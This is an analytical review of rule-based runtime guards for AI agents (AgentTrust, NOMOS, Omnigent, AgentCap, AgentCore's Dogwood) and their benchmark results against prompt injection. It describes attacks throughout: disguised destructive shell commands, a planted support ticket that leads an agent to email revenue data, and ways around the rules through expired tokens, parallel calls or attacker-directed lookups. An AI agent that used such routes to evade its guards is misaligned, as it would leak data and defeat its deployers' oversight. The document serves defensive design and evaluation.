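AgentTrust has 170 rules. Each contains a pattern to look for in an action's text, a risk level and a decision. A rule can also specify types of action, such as reading a file or making a network request. One rule blocks commands that download a script and run it immediately. Another warns when an agent opens a file that may contain passwords. A separate analyser uses 42 patterns to look for risky file, shell, network and credential operations.

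Text patterns are easy to evade. The command `rm -rf /` tries to delete everything on a computer, and `r=rm; $r -rf /` does the same without containing the text `rm -rf`. Without running the command, AgentTrust rewrites it in up to nine ways to expose such disguises. It checks every version and keeps the most severe result.

Yang tested AgentTrust on two collections of single actions. The first had 300 scenarios, which Yang wrote and labelled while developing the rules. The second had 630, of which 188 were safe, 98 deserved a warning and 344 should be blocked. Yang assembled the second collection after freezing a version of the rules. Yang then added rules for the attacks that AgentTrust missed, but kept those attacks in the test. The results therefore show how well AgentTrust handles known cases, and may overstate its performance on new ones.

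AgentTrust's rules gave the right decision on 95.0% of the smaller collection. For the larger one, Yang reports 96.7% in one set of results and 95.4% in a comparison with other methods. In that comparison, a dangerous action counts as missed if the system allows it or only warns about it:

| Method, on 630 scenarios | Correct decisions | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
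| 50 simple text patterns | 37.9% | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, a language model from 2024 | 85.1% | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| AgentTrust's rules | 95.4% | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| AgentTrust's rules plus DeepSeek-V3 | 90.5% | 0.3% | 4.8% |

The language model missed far fewer dangerous actions than AgentTrust, although Yang claims that AgentTrust wins on every measure. Together they caught nearly all the dangerous actions, but flagged more than twice as many safe actions as AgentTrust's rules alone. A typical decision took AgentTrust about two milliseconds and the model more than a second.

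When Yang turned off the step that exposes disguised commands, the share of dangerous actions missed in the larger collection rose from 6.4% to 15.7%. Adding more rules helped less consistently. On the 300 scenarios, early versions improved from 44.3% with 22 rules to 94.0% with 68. A version with 86 rules then reached 97.7%, but the version with 170 scored 97.0%, or 95.0% without four extra rules that match invented website names in the tests. The additional rules may help with commands that those scenarios do not contain.

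AgentTrust also has a component that checks for dangerous sequences of actions, but turning it off did not change the test results because every test consisted of a single action. Text patterns also can't determine what data a command will handle. For example, AgentTrust allowed a command that uploads whatever another program passes to it, although Yang thought it needed review. Whether that upload is harmful depends on the data, which does not appear in the command.

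### NOMOS: turning a written policy into rules

Companies often already have policies in ordinary language, such as "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns these into selector rules. All three work at Corners, the company that developed NOMOS, and the results are self-reported.

NOMOS produces two kinds of rule. A "forbidden" rule blocks a tool while a condition holds, such as blocking flight changes while a booking is in basic economy. A "precondition" rule blocks a tool until a condition holds, such as blocking a cancellation until the customer has confirmed it. When it is unknown whether the condition holds, a "forbidden" rule lets the call through but a "precondition" rule blocks it. NOMOS therefore prefers preconditions for policies about confirmation or authorisation.

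It creates the rules in four steps:

1. A conventional program splits the written policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause by choosing from a fixed list of conditions that a person has prepared. It can only express "block when" followed by a condition, and the condition determines which kind of rule results. NOMOS repeats this step five times.
3. Another conventional program checks the proposals against the definitions of the available tools. It repairs or rejects faulty ones, merges duplicates, and discards those that too few of the five runs produced.
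4. NOMOS saves the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from, and a record of every repair and rejection.

The third step is necessary because NOMOS enforces rules exactly as written. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. No conversation could have got past that point. NOMOS repaired the rule by removing those two tools from its selector.

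NOMOS also checks that a rule requiring confirmation covers only tools that change something, since otherwise an agent would need permission to look up a flight. It checks that a rule testing an argument applies to tools that have that argument, and it rejects a rule if no available tool could ever satisfy the rule's condition.

The model proposed 79 rules for an airline policy, which were reduced to 10, and 53 for a retail policy, which were reduced to 5. Most of the reduction came from merging duplicates, but 36.7% of the airline proposals and 13.2% of the retail ones had structural faults. When Yu and colleagues turned off all the checks in a separate experiment, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work.

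These checks examine each rule separately, so two rules can still block each other. They also cannot detect a rule that misstates the policy. To find such rules, NOMOS replays past conversations in which the agent succeeded without any rules, and counts how many of its tool calls each rule would have refused. In a telecoms example, the policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model wrote a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when they are appropriate. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful conversations, so NOMOS flagged it for repair.

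### How the NOMOS rules performed

Yu and colleagues tested the airline and retail rules on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. They used separate, handwritten rules to count how many of the agent's changes broke the policy.

| | Changes that broke policy, without NOMOS | Changes that broke policy, with NOMOS | Tasks completed, without and with NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
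| Airline | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) | 39.2%, 47.6% |
| Retail | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) | 52.4%, 50.2% |

Neither difference in tasks completed was statistically significant, although the airline agent became significantly more likely to succeed on the same task two, three or four times running. Part of the drop in violations depends on a strict reading of the policies, in which each change needs its own confirmation. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the violation rates without NOMOS fall to 36.8% and 13.6%, still well above the 2.6% and 5.3% with it. The handwritten rules cover only some of each policy, so they miss violations of the rest.

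Some of the remaining errors came from selectors that name tools. The retail rule requiring confirmation did not include `modify_user_address`, so the agent could change a customer's address without asking. Nine of the 40 remaining retail violations were calls to that tool. As with `post_message`, the selector omitted a tool it needed to cover, but `modify_user_address` had been there from the beginning.

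The airline rules made the opposite error. The policy prohibits flight changes on basic economy bookings but allows cabin upgrades. One tool handles both, and the rule blocked it completely. Yu and colleagues found four upgrades that it wrongly refused. Their handwritten rules had the same flaw, so comparing the two rule sets could not reveal it.

The researchers also tested NOMOS against prompt injection using AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. AgentDojo has no written policies, so they wrote their own. In its banking tasks, attacks succeeded in 46.5% of 288 trials without NOMOS and in none with it. Three rules covered nine attack goals, because most of the attacks tried to send money to someone the user had not named and had never paid. NOMOS takes its facts only from the user's messages and the results of tool calls, so planted text claiming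 the user has approved a payment does not satisfy a rule.

The figure of zero excludes one kind of harm. In 8 of the 288 trials, the agent followed an injected instruction to make a payment, and the money went to someone the user had paid before. The rules allowed these payments because they checked whether the recipient was familiar, not whether the user had asked for the payment.

For comparison, Yu and colleagues ran Progent, which writes new rules for each task based on the user's request. Attacks succeeded in 5.6% of trials. Most of these involved requests that did not name the recipient, such as "pay the bill, like last month", so Progent had no basis for restricting where the money went. NOMOS had a general rule about recipients and blocked those payments. It also blocked a legitimate payment to an account whose number appeared only in a bill.

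This side effect was much worse in AgentDojo's Slack tasks. One proposed rule checked an argument called `recipient`, but the tool it covered had no such argument, so the rule never blocked anything. NOMOS replaced it with a broader rule that blocks any call whose target the user did not name. Successful attacks fell from 15 of 105 trials to none. But ordinary Slack tasks often require the agent to find a person or channel by reading messages, and the new rule also blocked calls to those targets. With no attack present, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

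## Checks on which capabilities occur together

A selector rule can judge a tool call without any record of earlier ones. A correlation check needs a record, and the simplest kind keeps only a set of capability labels. Let H be the labels collected before a proposed action a, whose own labels are λ(a). The policy engine denies a if there is a forbidden combination S such that

S ⊆ H ∪ λ(a).

The policy engine adds the new action's labels, λ(a), to those already in H and checks whether the result contains a complete forbidden combination. If it doesn't, the action runs and H becomes H ∪ λ(a). If the engine denies the action, H doesn't change.

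H starts empty, and the policy engine denies any action that would complete a forbidden combination, so H can never contain one. This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the labels.

The check takes little compute and is easy to understand because a set holds very little information. But H doesn't record which action came first, how often the agent did something, or whether the text of an email came from a file the agent had read. The policy engine also never removes labels from H during a session. As H grows, the engine may refuse more kinds of action but never fewer, so an agent that does many different things in one session may be unable to finish its work.

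### Omnigent and the support ticket

Omnigent is open-source software from Databricks that runs other agent harnesses, including the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, so that one set of rules can cover all of them. Zaharia, Nasi and colleagues explain in *Contextual Policies in Omnigent* how its rules use the history of a session. A policy author writes a function that takes a new event, such as a tool call or its result, and stored information about the session. The function returns updated information and a decision to allow the event, deny it, alter it or ask the user. Omnigent's server keeps the information until the next event. The software is still an alpha release, and every account of it given here comes from Databricks.

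The lethal-trifecta policy that Sinha and colleagues built for Omnigent is a set check with one forbidden combination. In the support-ticket attack, it works like this:

| Proposed call | H before the call | Label of the call | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket`, ticket 4417 | empty | untrusted input | Allow |
| `read_internal_doc`, third-quarter revenue | untrusted input | private data | Allow |
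| `send_email`, to the outside mailbox | untrusted input, private data | external communication | Deny |

When Sinha and colleagues repeated the attack with this policy attached, the agent read the ticket and the revenue document, but the policy denied the email. The agent reported that the policy had blocked a likely attempt to steal data.

A person assigns the labels in the agent's configuration, and the agent cannot change them while it runs. If it could, a planted instruction could cause it to reclassify the revenue document as public. The labels can also depend on a call's arguments, so that fetching a web page counts as untrusted input only if the page is external.

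Unlike the general formula, Omnigent's policy denies only outbound calls. Suppose the agent reads a ticket, emails the customer to say it is looking into the problem, and then tries to open an internal document. Under the general formula, the policy engine would deny opening the document because that would complete the trifecta. Omnigent lets the agent open the document and denies the next email instead. This is more convenient and no less safe here, since the first email could not have contained information from the document, which the agent had not yet read.

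### The claim of "no false positives"

Sinha and colleagues say their policy produces no false positives, meaning it does not block harmless work. They support this with one session, in which a customer asks for a new password-reset link. The agent reads the ticket and replies by email without opening any internal document. The session never acquires the label "private data", so the policy allows the reply.

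The policy does less well in their attack demonstration, where the employee asked the agent to send the customer a status update. Once the agent has read both the ticket and the revenue document, the policy denies every outbound call for the rest of the session. The status update is an outbound call, so under the rule as described, the customer would get no reply.

Sinha and colleagues could defend this refusal, because the agent was following an attacker's instructions by then and any email it wrote might have contained the figures. But a harmless ticket can produce the same labels. Suppose a customer asks what it would cost to renew, and the agent finds the answer in an internal document. When it tries to reply, H already contains "untrusted input" and "private data", so the policy denies the email. This is a false alarm, because nobody was attacking the agent and the customer was entitled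 to the answer.

Such tickets are probably common. Sinha and colleagues describe a support agent's job as reading a ticket, looking up whatever it needs, and replying. If the lookup involves anything labelled private, this ordinary job requires the forbidden combination. The claim of no false positives is true of sessions that collect only one or two of the three labels, but the same would be true of any rule that forbids only the full set.

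A deployer can reduce these false alarms by labeling documents more finely, so that a price list customers may see does not count as private data. Someone then has to classify the documents and keep the labels up to date. Sinha and colleagues also say that an internal search that finds nothing does not add the "private data" label. This avoids some needless refusals, but an empty result can be informative. An outsider could file a ticket asking whether the company has a document about a particular person, and the agent's reply would reveal the answer.

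Another option is to ask a person for approval. Omnigent includes a policy that keeps a running risk score for each session. A routine tool call might add a point or two, while opening a highly confidential document adds many more. When the score reaches a threshold, the agent needs the user's approval to send an email or share a file. In the renewal example, an employee could check the reply and send it. That works only if the employee reads the email before approving it, but most testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command.

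A single score also doesn't show what produced it. Fifty routine searches could add as many points as reading one confidential document, so the agent would need the same approval to send an email in either session, although only the second contains a secret. A set of labels distinguishes the two sessions.

Starting a new session for the reply does not help much. The new session has an empty H, but it also lacks the information the reply needs. If someone copies the renewal price across, the "private data" label should go with it; otherwise, the check no longer protects the data.

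Companies that use the managed version of Omnigent may not be able to use the lethal-trifecta policy. According to Databricks, that version supports only the policies that come with the software. Zaharia and colleagues list four of these, which cover Google Drive documents, risk scores, spending and the user's stated purpose, but the lethal-trifecta policy is not among them.

### Capabilities granted and capabilities used

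Omnigent's policy counts the capabilities that an agent has used. A check can instead count the capabilities that the agent has been granted, whether or not it uses them. Let G be the combined labels of all the agent's tools. An agent can use only the tools it has, so H is always a subset of G. If G contains no forbidden combination, no session can complete one, and the policy engine does not have to store any state.

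G can contain a forbidden combination that H does not. The support agent's three tools carry all three trifecta labels, so G contains the forbidden combination from the start, but in the password-reset session H contains only two of the labels. A check on granted capabilities would reject the agent outright because of what it might do, while a check on used capabilities would let it handle that ticket.

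Checking granted permissions for dangerous combinations is older than AI agents. In 2009, William Enck, Machigar Ongtang and Patrick McDaniel described Kirin, a modified installer for Android phones. Each Android app came with a list of the permissions it requested. Kirin compared this list with a set of rules and rejected any app that requested a forbidden combination. One rule blocked apps that could detect phone calls, record audio and use the internet, because such an app could record a conversation and upload it. Android held each app to its list, so the list was an upper limit on what the app could do, as G is for an agent.

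Enck and his colleagues tried Kirin on 311 popular apps, and its rules flagged ten. Five did something dangerous, while the other five had a reasonable need for the permissions. Other researchers later derived forbidden combinations from samples of malware instead of writing the rules by hand. In one experiment, these rules detected up to 96% of malicious apps but correctly classified at most 88% of harmless ones. Android researchers also began to compare the permissions an app requested with those its code used, since many apps request more than they need.

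Bernstein applies the same kind of check to AI agents by refusing to launch any agent that has the full trifecta. The check happens before the agent has read anything, so a prompt injection cannot influence the decision. Bernstein describes the refusal as immune to bypass, and a setting that relaxes other rules for unattended work does not affect it, but an operator can turn the check off.

Bernstein's documentation also acknowledges two gaps. The check ignores a tool's arguments, so it treats commenting on a public issue the same as commenting on a private one. It also covers only declared tools, and a coding agent may reach the network by some other route. The documentation therefore recommends combining the check with a sandbox and network restrictions.

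*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes removing a permission instead of refusing the agent. Two sources first suggest what an agent should be able to do, and the organisation's data policy then removes any permission that would complete a forbidden combination. In the paper's example, an agent that can read a database may not also send external email or make web requests, so it keeps its database access but loses the outbound permissions. The paper says this makes the lethal trifecta "structurally impossible", but that is true only for the permissions the policy names. For example, an agent that could post to a customer's chat channel could still send the data out.

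The same paper describes a task that such a rule would make difficult. A security agent has to search the internet for details of a software flaw and then check whether the company's model-training system uses the affected library. If the agent can also read the company's model weights, an attacker who hijacks it could upload them. Removing its internet access protects the weights but prevents the search. The company could give the search and the internal check to separate agents, or find a narrower permission that lets the agent read the training system's list of libraries but not the weights.

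The four approaches treat the support agent very differently:

| When the check runs | Example | What it counts | Effect on the support agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At installation | Kirin, with a trifecta rule | Permissions requested | Rejects it |
| When granting permissions | *Dynamic Capability Scoping*, with its database rule applied to documents | Permissions about to be granted | Removes external email |
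| At launch | Bernstein | Labels of all its tools | Refuses to start it |
| At each call | Omnigent | Labels of the tools used so far | Starts it, then denies email after both reads |

An early check depends on an accurate list of what an agent can do. *ACaM* (2026) describes a program that derives this list from the agent's code before deployment. Conventional code analysis determines what it can, and a language model fills in the rest but cannot overrule the analysis. The program then looks for dangerous paths through the code. It can find a capability that a tool's description leaves out, but the paper assumes that nobody wrote the code to evade analysis.

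Early checks suit agents with narrow jobs. If an agent only summarises public web pages, its owner loses nothing by never giving it private data. A support agent or general assistant needs all three capabilities at one time or another for its ordinary work, so the owner usually has to accept an agent that cannot do its job or switch the early check off. Checking each call lets the agent do more, but the policy engine then has to keep an accurate record of the session.

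### AgentCap: seven conditions for each call

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that blocks forbidden combinations and also runs several other checks. It uses "capability" in the older sense of an unforgeable permission. When an agent proposes a tool call, a policy engine decides whether to issue a capability token for it. The token is a signed record of the agent, the session, the permitted action and resource, the declared purpose, the expiry time, and the number of calls it covers. A separate gateway checks the token before passing the call to the tool.

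The policy engine issues a token only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The agent is not sandboxed, which means that AgentCap has not cut off its access after suspicious behaviour.
2. The requested capability is in the catalogue.
3. Sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, do not come only from untrusted content.
4. The purpose that the agent declares is on the list for this capability.
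5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent holds a valid token, from the same session, for every capability that this one requires.
7. The new token would not create a forbidden combination with capabilities already held in the session.

In the banking policy, for example, a token for `send_money` lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The agent must have a trust score of at least 0.8, must declare that it is paying a bill or sending a payment, and must already hold a token for `get_balance`. AgentCap also checks where the recipient's details came from.

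The purpose condition is weak because the model itself declares the purpose, so a hijacked agent can simply choose one from the list. The third condition is much harder to fake. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill and a planted instruction supplies a different recipient, AgentCap refuses the payment because that recipient appears only in untrusted content. This condition tracks where a piece of data came from, which a set of labels cannot do.

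The seventh condition is the set check. A policy author puts capabilities into groups, which serve the same purpose as capability labels, and then writes a `deny_combination` rule naming the groups that an agent may not hold together. With invented names, such a rule could read:

```
deny_combination no_leak {
  private_read + external_send
}
```

AgentCap counts each denied request as suspicious and lowers the agent's trust score. With the default settings, the score starts at 0.8 and drops by 30% of its current value after each suspicious event. Three events in a row reduce it to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. The agent loses permission to write after the second event and all its permissions after the third.

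A false alarm from a combination rule counts as one of these events, and a single one would take an agent's score below the 0.8 that the banking policy requires for `send_money`. Each normal action recovers 1% of the distance to a perfect score, so the agent would need 79 normal actions before it could send money again. An overly broad combination rule is therefore more disruptive here than it would be in Omnigent, where a denial doesn't affect unrelated work.

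### Why AgentCap cannot forbid exactly three things

The policy language accepts a `deny_combination` rule with three or more groups, but AgentCap converts it into rules about pairs. If an author forbids private data, untrusted input and external communication together, AgentCap forbids any two of them:

| What the support agent does in the session | Rule against all three | AgentCap's rules about pairs |
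|---|---|---|
| Reads a ticket and an internal document | Allow | Deny |
| Reads a ticket and replies | Allow | Deny |
| Reads an internal document and emails someone | Allow | Deny |
| Does all three | Deny | Deny |

These rules would prevent the support agent from answering even the password-reset ticket. AgentCap therefore cannot directly express the lethal trifecta or Meta's Rule of Two, which both allow any two of their three elements.

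A policy author would do better to forbid only the combination of private data access and external communication. The agent could then read tickets, consult internal documents and answer simple requests. But it could not email private data to anyone, even in a session with no untrusted content and so no obvious route for an attacker.

One advantage of rules about pairs is that a program can analyse a whole policy by examining only pairs of capabilities, rather than the much larger number of triples and bigger combinations. If every rule concerns two groups, a larger set of capabilities is permitted whenever each pair within it is permitted.

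### Expired tokens and remembered data

AgentCap's short-lived tokens make it less clear what "already held" means. Suppose a policy forbids combining private data with external communication, and each token lasts 30 seconds. An agent reads the revenue document and a minute later asks to send an email. The token for reading has expired, but the figures are still in the model's context.

Suresh and Gao do not say whether the expired token still counts. They describe the rules as preventing an agent from holding dangerous permissions "concurrently", which suggests that an expired token no longer counts. But elsewhere they refer to capabilities already held "in that session", which could include everything the agent has held since the session began.

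If the check ignores expired tokens, the rule is easy to get around. An attacker could plant an instruction to wait a minute between reading and sending, and a slow agent would get past the rule by accident. A token that covers one call might even stop counting as soon as the agent uses it. The rule would still prevent the agent from having both permissions at once, but it wouldn't prevent the leak.

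If expired tokens count until the session ends, the check works like H. This design is safer against data theft, because the danger comes from what the model has already read, not from whether it can read the file again. Omnigent's policy works this way, since a label remains for the rest of the session. A system with short-lived tokens can do the same by recording labels separately, so that they don't expire with the tokens.

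In systems with several agents, a dangerous combination of capabilities can be split between them. AgentCap lets an agent pass a token to another agent in the same session, but the passed token cannot carry more authority, last longer or allow more calls than the original. Agents can also exchange information without passing tokens, so an agent that has read the revenue figures could describe them to another that is allowed to send email. Omnigent treats the instructions one agent gives another as untrusted input, so an agent that receives them and reads private data cannot send that data out. Sinha and colleagues do not discuss private data that the first agent includes in those instructions.

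### Finding mistakes in a policy before deployment

AgentCap includes a static analyser, a program that examines the policy without running the agent. It reports which pairs of capabilities the policy permits and the largest set an agent can hold at once. It also checks whether the policy is too loose, letting an agent hold both access to sensitive data and a way to send it out, or too strict, preventing an agent from holding all the capabilities a legitimate task needs together.

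Suresh and Gao ran the analyser on a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, which form 28 pairs. The policy prohibited six of the pairs, and the analyser found no permitted combination of sensitive data and external communication. But it found that no agent could ever use `delete_customer`, because the capability's required conditions conflicted with the rules about what an agent may not hold alongside it. Each part of the policy involved in this conflict could look sensible to someone reading it alone, as could the NOMOS rule that blocked the tools for logging in.

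Their banking policy contained a similar conflict. After they corrected it, the analyser checked all 55 pairs of the policy's 11 capabilities and found nine prohibited pairs and no route for data theft. It also confirmed that an agent could obtain the capabilities needed for all six legitimate tasks they had described. Both policies had this fault even though the language's designers wrote them, which is a good argument for checking policies automatically.

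The analyser's finding that there was no route for data theft depends on whether the labels are correct and which capabilities count as held. If capabilities no longer count once their tokens expire, an agent that can never hold two capabilities at the same time may still be able to use them one after the other.

### AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another prompt-injection benchmark, whose attacks include both direct harm and data theft. They used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4. AgentDojo provided 949 attacks and 97 tasks without an attack. InjecAgent provided 1,054 attacks, and the researchers added 51 tasks without an attack.

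In this table, the first figure in each pair is without AgentCap and the second is with it:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks | User's task completed despite the attack | Fall in tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63%, 5.09% | 73.61%, 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23%, 0.00% | 75.68%, 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24%, 8.63% | 74.10%, 62.24% | 11.7 points |
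| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95%, 0.00% | 72.96%, 65.37% | 5.9 points |

AgentCap greatly reduced successful attacks in all four settings. With it, agents under attack completed about as many tasks on AgentDojo but noticeably fewer on InjecAgent. Some of these losses are expected with a strict policy. AgentCap blocks a call if the agent has skipped a required step, if it tries to combine incompatible permissions, or if a sensitive argument has no trustworthy support. It returns the reason so the agent can try another way.

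Suresh and Gao ran each condition only once, so their results do not show how much the numbers would vary between runs. This matters most for the tasks without an attack, where the drops were three and seven tasks out of 97 on AgentDojo, and six and three out of 51 on InjecAgent. Repeating the experiment could change such small numbers, especially with GPT-5.4, which ran with its usual random variation. The fall in successful attacks is too large for chance to plausibly explain, but Suresh and Gao do not report testing the policy against attackers who had studied it and adapted their injections.

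Suresh and Gao also compared AgentCap with Progent, which writes new rules for each task. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, agents using AgentCap completed 78.35% of tasks when there was no attack and 74.88% under attack, compared with 68.04% and 59.64% for agents using Progent. They report that AgentCap also let fewer attacks succeed. They explain that Progent often restricts an argument to values it can predict from the user's request, so it blocks legitimate calls that use other values.

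Suresh and Gao, however, wrote AgentCap's policies by hand for each part of AgentDojo, using the descriptions of its tools and of the tasks that users would request. They finished these policies before running the tests and did not adjust them to the results. Progent's rules were written during the task by GPT-4o, the same model that ran the agent. The comparison shows that a careful person who knows the likely tasks can write better rules than GPT-4o wrote for itself. A company whose employees use an agent for unpredictable work would not know the likely tasks in advance.

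### What the combination rules contributed

Suresh and Gao benchmarked all seven conditions together. They did not repeat the tests with the combination rules turned off, or with only those rules turned on, so the results don't show how many attacks the combination rules stopped or how many legitimate calls they blocked.

Other conditions may account for much of the improvement. For example, AgentCap's check on the source of a recipient's details is designed for the payment attacks that dominate AgentDojo's banking tasks. The attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o also provide little evidence about combinations. Some only tried to make the model write a particular reply, which involves no tool. In others, the attacker supplied an argument that the policy did not protect, or the harmful value arrived through a field that nobody had marked as untrusted.

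Suresh and Gao also built five small scenarios to test individual parts of AgentCap. In the only one that isolates the combination rules, an agent attempted two prohibited combinations and AgentCap blocked both. This shows that the software enforces the rules, but not how often real attacks or ordinary work involve a forbidden combination.

The combination check adds negligible delay. It took a median of 0.6 microseconds, and no part of AgentCap that the researchers timed took longer than 0.2 milliseconds. AgentCap also logs the exact reason for every refusal, so the logs from the benchmark runs could be used to count how often the combination rules refused a call during attacks and during ordinary tasks, but Suresh and Gao do not report this.

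## Checks on order, time and data flow

A set of capability labels records what an agent has done in a session, but not when it acted or which data it used. Suppose a company forbids the pair "private data" and "external communication", and its support agent has three sessions:

- **The leak.** The agent reads the third-quarter revenue figures and emails them to an outsider.
- **The closed ticket.** The agent reads the figures, but its email to the customer says only that the ticket is closed.
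- **The early email.** The agent emails the customer first, then reads the figures and sends nothing more.

All three sessions collect the same two labels, but only the leak harms the company.

| Session | Set check | Order check | Data-flow check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leak | Denies the email | Denies the email | Denies the email |
| The closed ticket | Denies the email | Denies the email | Allows both calls |
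| The early email | Denies the read | Allows both calls | Allows both calls |

A set check denies whichever call would complete the pair, so an agent that has already sent an external email can't open a private document afterward. An order check, such as Omnigent's lethal-trifecta policy, denies an external message only if the agent has already read private data.

A data-flow check tests whether the email contains the private data or depends on it. This is what the company cares about, but it is hard to determine. In conventional software, a program can track a value as the code copies it between variables. An agent's data passes through a language model, which may quote the figures, round them, call them "a strong quarter" or not use them. Searching the email for the exact figures would miss the vague description. Treating everything the model writes after the read as private would catch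 that description, but would also deny the closed-ticket email, as an order check does.

### Temporal policies in AgentCore

Amazon's AgentCore supports order checks through temporal policies, which AWS's *Temporal policies* defines as policies whose decisions depend on what the agent has done in a session. Authors write them in Dogwood, the extension of Cedar that AWS released as open source in August 2026. AgentCore records up to three kinds of event for each tool call:

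- a `request`, when the policy engine authorises the call, with the call's arguments;
- a `response`, when the tool succeeds, with the arguments and the results;
- an `error`, when the policy engine denies the call or the tool fails.

A Dogwood rule can refer to these events. With invented names for the support agent's tools, an order check could look like this:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Support___send_email",
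  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"support-gateway"
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h
    AgentCore::Action::"Support___read_internal_doc"::request{
      eventResource: resource
    }
};
```

The condition `formerly within 24h` holds if a matching event occurred in the past 24 hours, the longest window AWS allows. The line `eventResource: resource` limits the match to events at the same gateway. This rule would deny the email in the leak and the one in the closed-ticket session, but allow the early email.

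Adding a second `formerly` condition for `read_ticket`, joined with `&&`, would make this a lethal-trifecta rule, because the agent would lose email access only after reading both a ticket and an internal document. Dogwood can express this rule and AgentCap cannot, but Dogwood's conditions name individual tools. AWS allows three temporal operators per policy, so if the company had ten tools that read private data, it would need at least four rules to cover them all.

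### Excluding two actions in either order

The rule above blocks a combination of actions in only one order, which is enough against data theft. Other combinations are unsafe in either order. For example, an adviser's agent should not open the confidential files of two rival clients.

AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* shows how to write such an exclusion for a banking agent that may not both transfer funds and fetch a transaction history within two minutes. It takes two rules, given here with shortened names:

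```
forbid (principal, action == "get_transaction_history", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 2m "transfer_funds"::request{ eventResource: resource }
};

forbid (principal, action == "transfer_funds", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 2m "get_transaction_history"::request{ eventResource: resource }
};
```

| Requests within two minutes | With only the rule on `get_transaction_history` | With both rules |
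|---|---|---|
| Transfer, then history | Denies the history | Denies the history |
| History, then transfer | Allows both | Denies the transfer |

If a policy author leaves out one of the rules, the agent can still make the calls in one order, and a test that tries only the other order will pass. Both rules match `request` events, so the exclusion begins as soon as the policy engine authorises one of the calls, before the tool finishes. Together, the two rules work like a set check that covers only the last two minutes.

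### Transfers only to an account the agent has looked up

Dogwood can also compare a value in the current call with a value from an earlier one. In another of AWS's examples, a `permit` rule for `transfer_funds` has this condition:

```
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h "get_account_balance"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    output.accountId: context.input.toAccount
  }
}
```

The last comparison requires the transfer's destination to equal an account number that the balance tool returned within the past hour. If the agent looks up one account and then tries to pay another, or makes no lookup at all, AgentCore denies the transfer. The lookup needs its own `permit`, because AgentCore records a denied lookup as an `error`, which this condition does not match.

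AWS presents the rule as a way to stop an agent from paying an account number it made up. It works well for that, because account numbers must match exactly. It is weaker against prompt injection, because it checks only where the number came from, not whether the user wanted to pay that account. If the balance tool can look up the attacker's account, the attacker can plant instructions for the agent to do that first, and the transfer will then satisfy the rule.

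The rule is a limited form of data-flow tracking that works only if the agent copies the value unchanged. It would not help with the revenue figures, which the agent could leak in many different words.

### Approvals, counts and sums

The same past event can satisfy a `formerly` condition more than once. AWS gives the example of an agent that may sell shares only if someone approved a sale of the same stock, in the same quantity, within the past hour. Under this rule, one approval for 100 shares would let the agent sell 100 shares repeatedly until the hour was up.

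The `since` operator can limit an approval to a single use. It holds if one event occurred within the window and another has not occurred after it. A rule for share sales could require that an approval arrived within the past hour and that the agent has completed no sale since. Once a sale goes through, the agent needs a new approval.

Dogwood can also count events or add up their arguments. One of AWS's rules denies a fourth transfer within five minutes. Another denies any transfer that would bring the five-minute total to $3,000 or more, so an agent could make two $1,000 transfers but not a third.

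The choice between `request` and `response` matters when an agent makes several calls at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) repeats a warning from AWS about a $5,000 limit. If an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 before any has finished, a rule that adds up responses gets a total of zero each time and allows all three, for $6,000. A rule that adds up requests gets $2,000, then $4,000, then $6,000, and denies the last transfer.

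Some rules have to match responses instead of requests. One example is a rule that requires a one-minute pause between transfers. If it matched requests, each new transfer would match its own request event, and the agent could never transfer anything. The single-use approval has to match completed actions for the same reason, so parallel calls can get past it. If an agent requested two sales at the same time, both would pass on one approval, because neither has completed when AgentCore checks the other.

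Such mistakes are more serious in Dogwood because the automated reasoning that finds contradictory Cedar rules does not work on temporal conditions. According to InfoQ, AWS made Dogwood a separate language so that companies with ordinary Cedar rules would keep this analysis. Evaluation can also slow down as the record of events grows. AgentCore can log what a temporal policy would decide without enforcing it, so authors can at least try a rule on real traffic first.

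When an author adds or edits a temporal policy, AgentCore ends the sessions already open under that policy engine, because their histories no longer match the rules. New sessions start with no history, so in the support example the policy engine would have no record that an agent had read the revenue figures, even if the figures were still in the model's context.

### Policies on paths

Dogwood is one way to write rules about history. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give a general definition that covers simpler and more complex rules too. They define a policy as a function

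π(A, P, a, Σ) → [0, 1]

with four inputs:

- A is the agent's identity, with details such as its owner and registered purpose.
- P is the path so far, meaning every completed step with its type, input and output.
- a is the action that the agent proposes next. Its input is known, but its output is not.
- Σ is the organisation's shared state, which holds facts about all of its agents, such as which of them has read which kind of data.

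The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. The function must give the same result for the same inputs, so that an auditor can reproduce each decision. When a language model judges actions, Kaptein and colleagues therefore do not count it as a policy. They treat its verdict as one more step in the path.

Existing methods use some of these inputs and ignore others:

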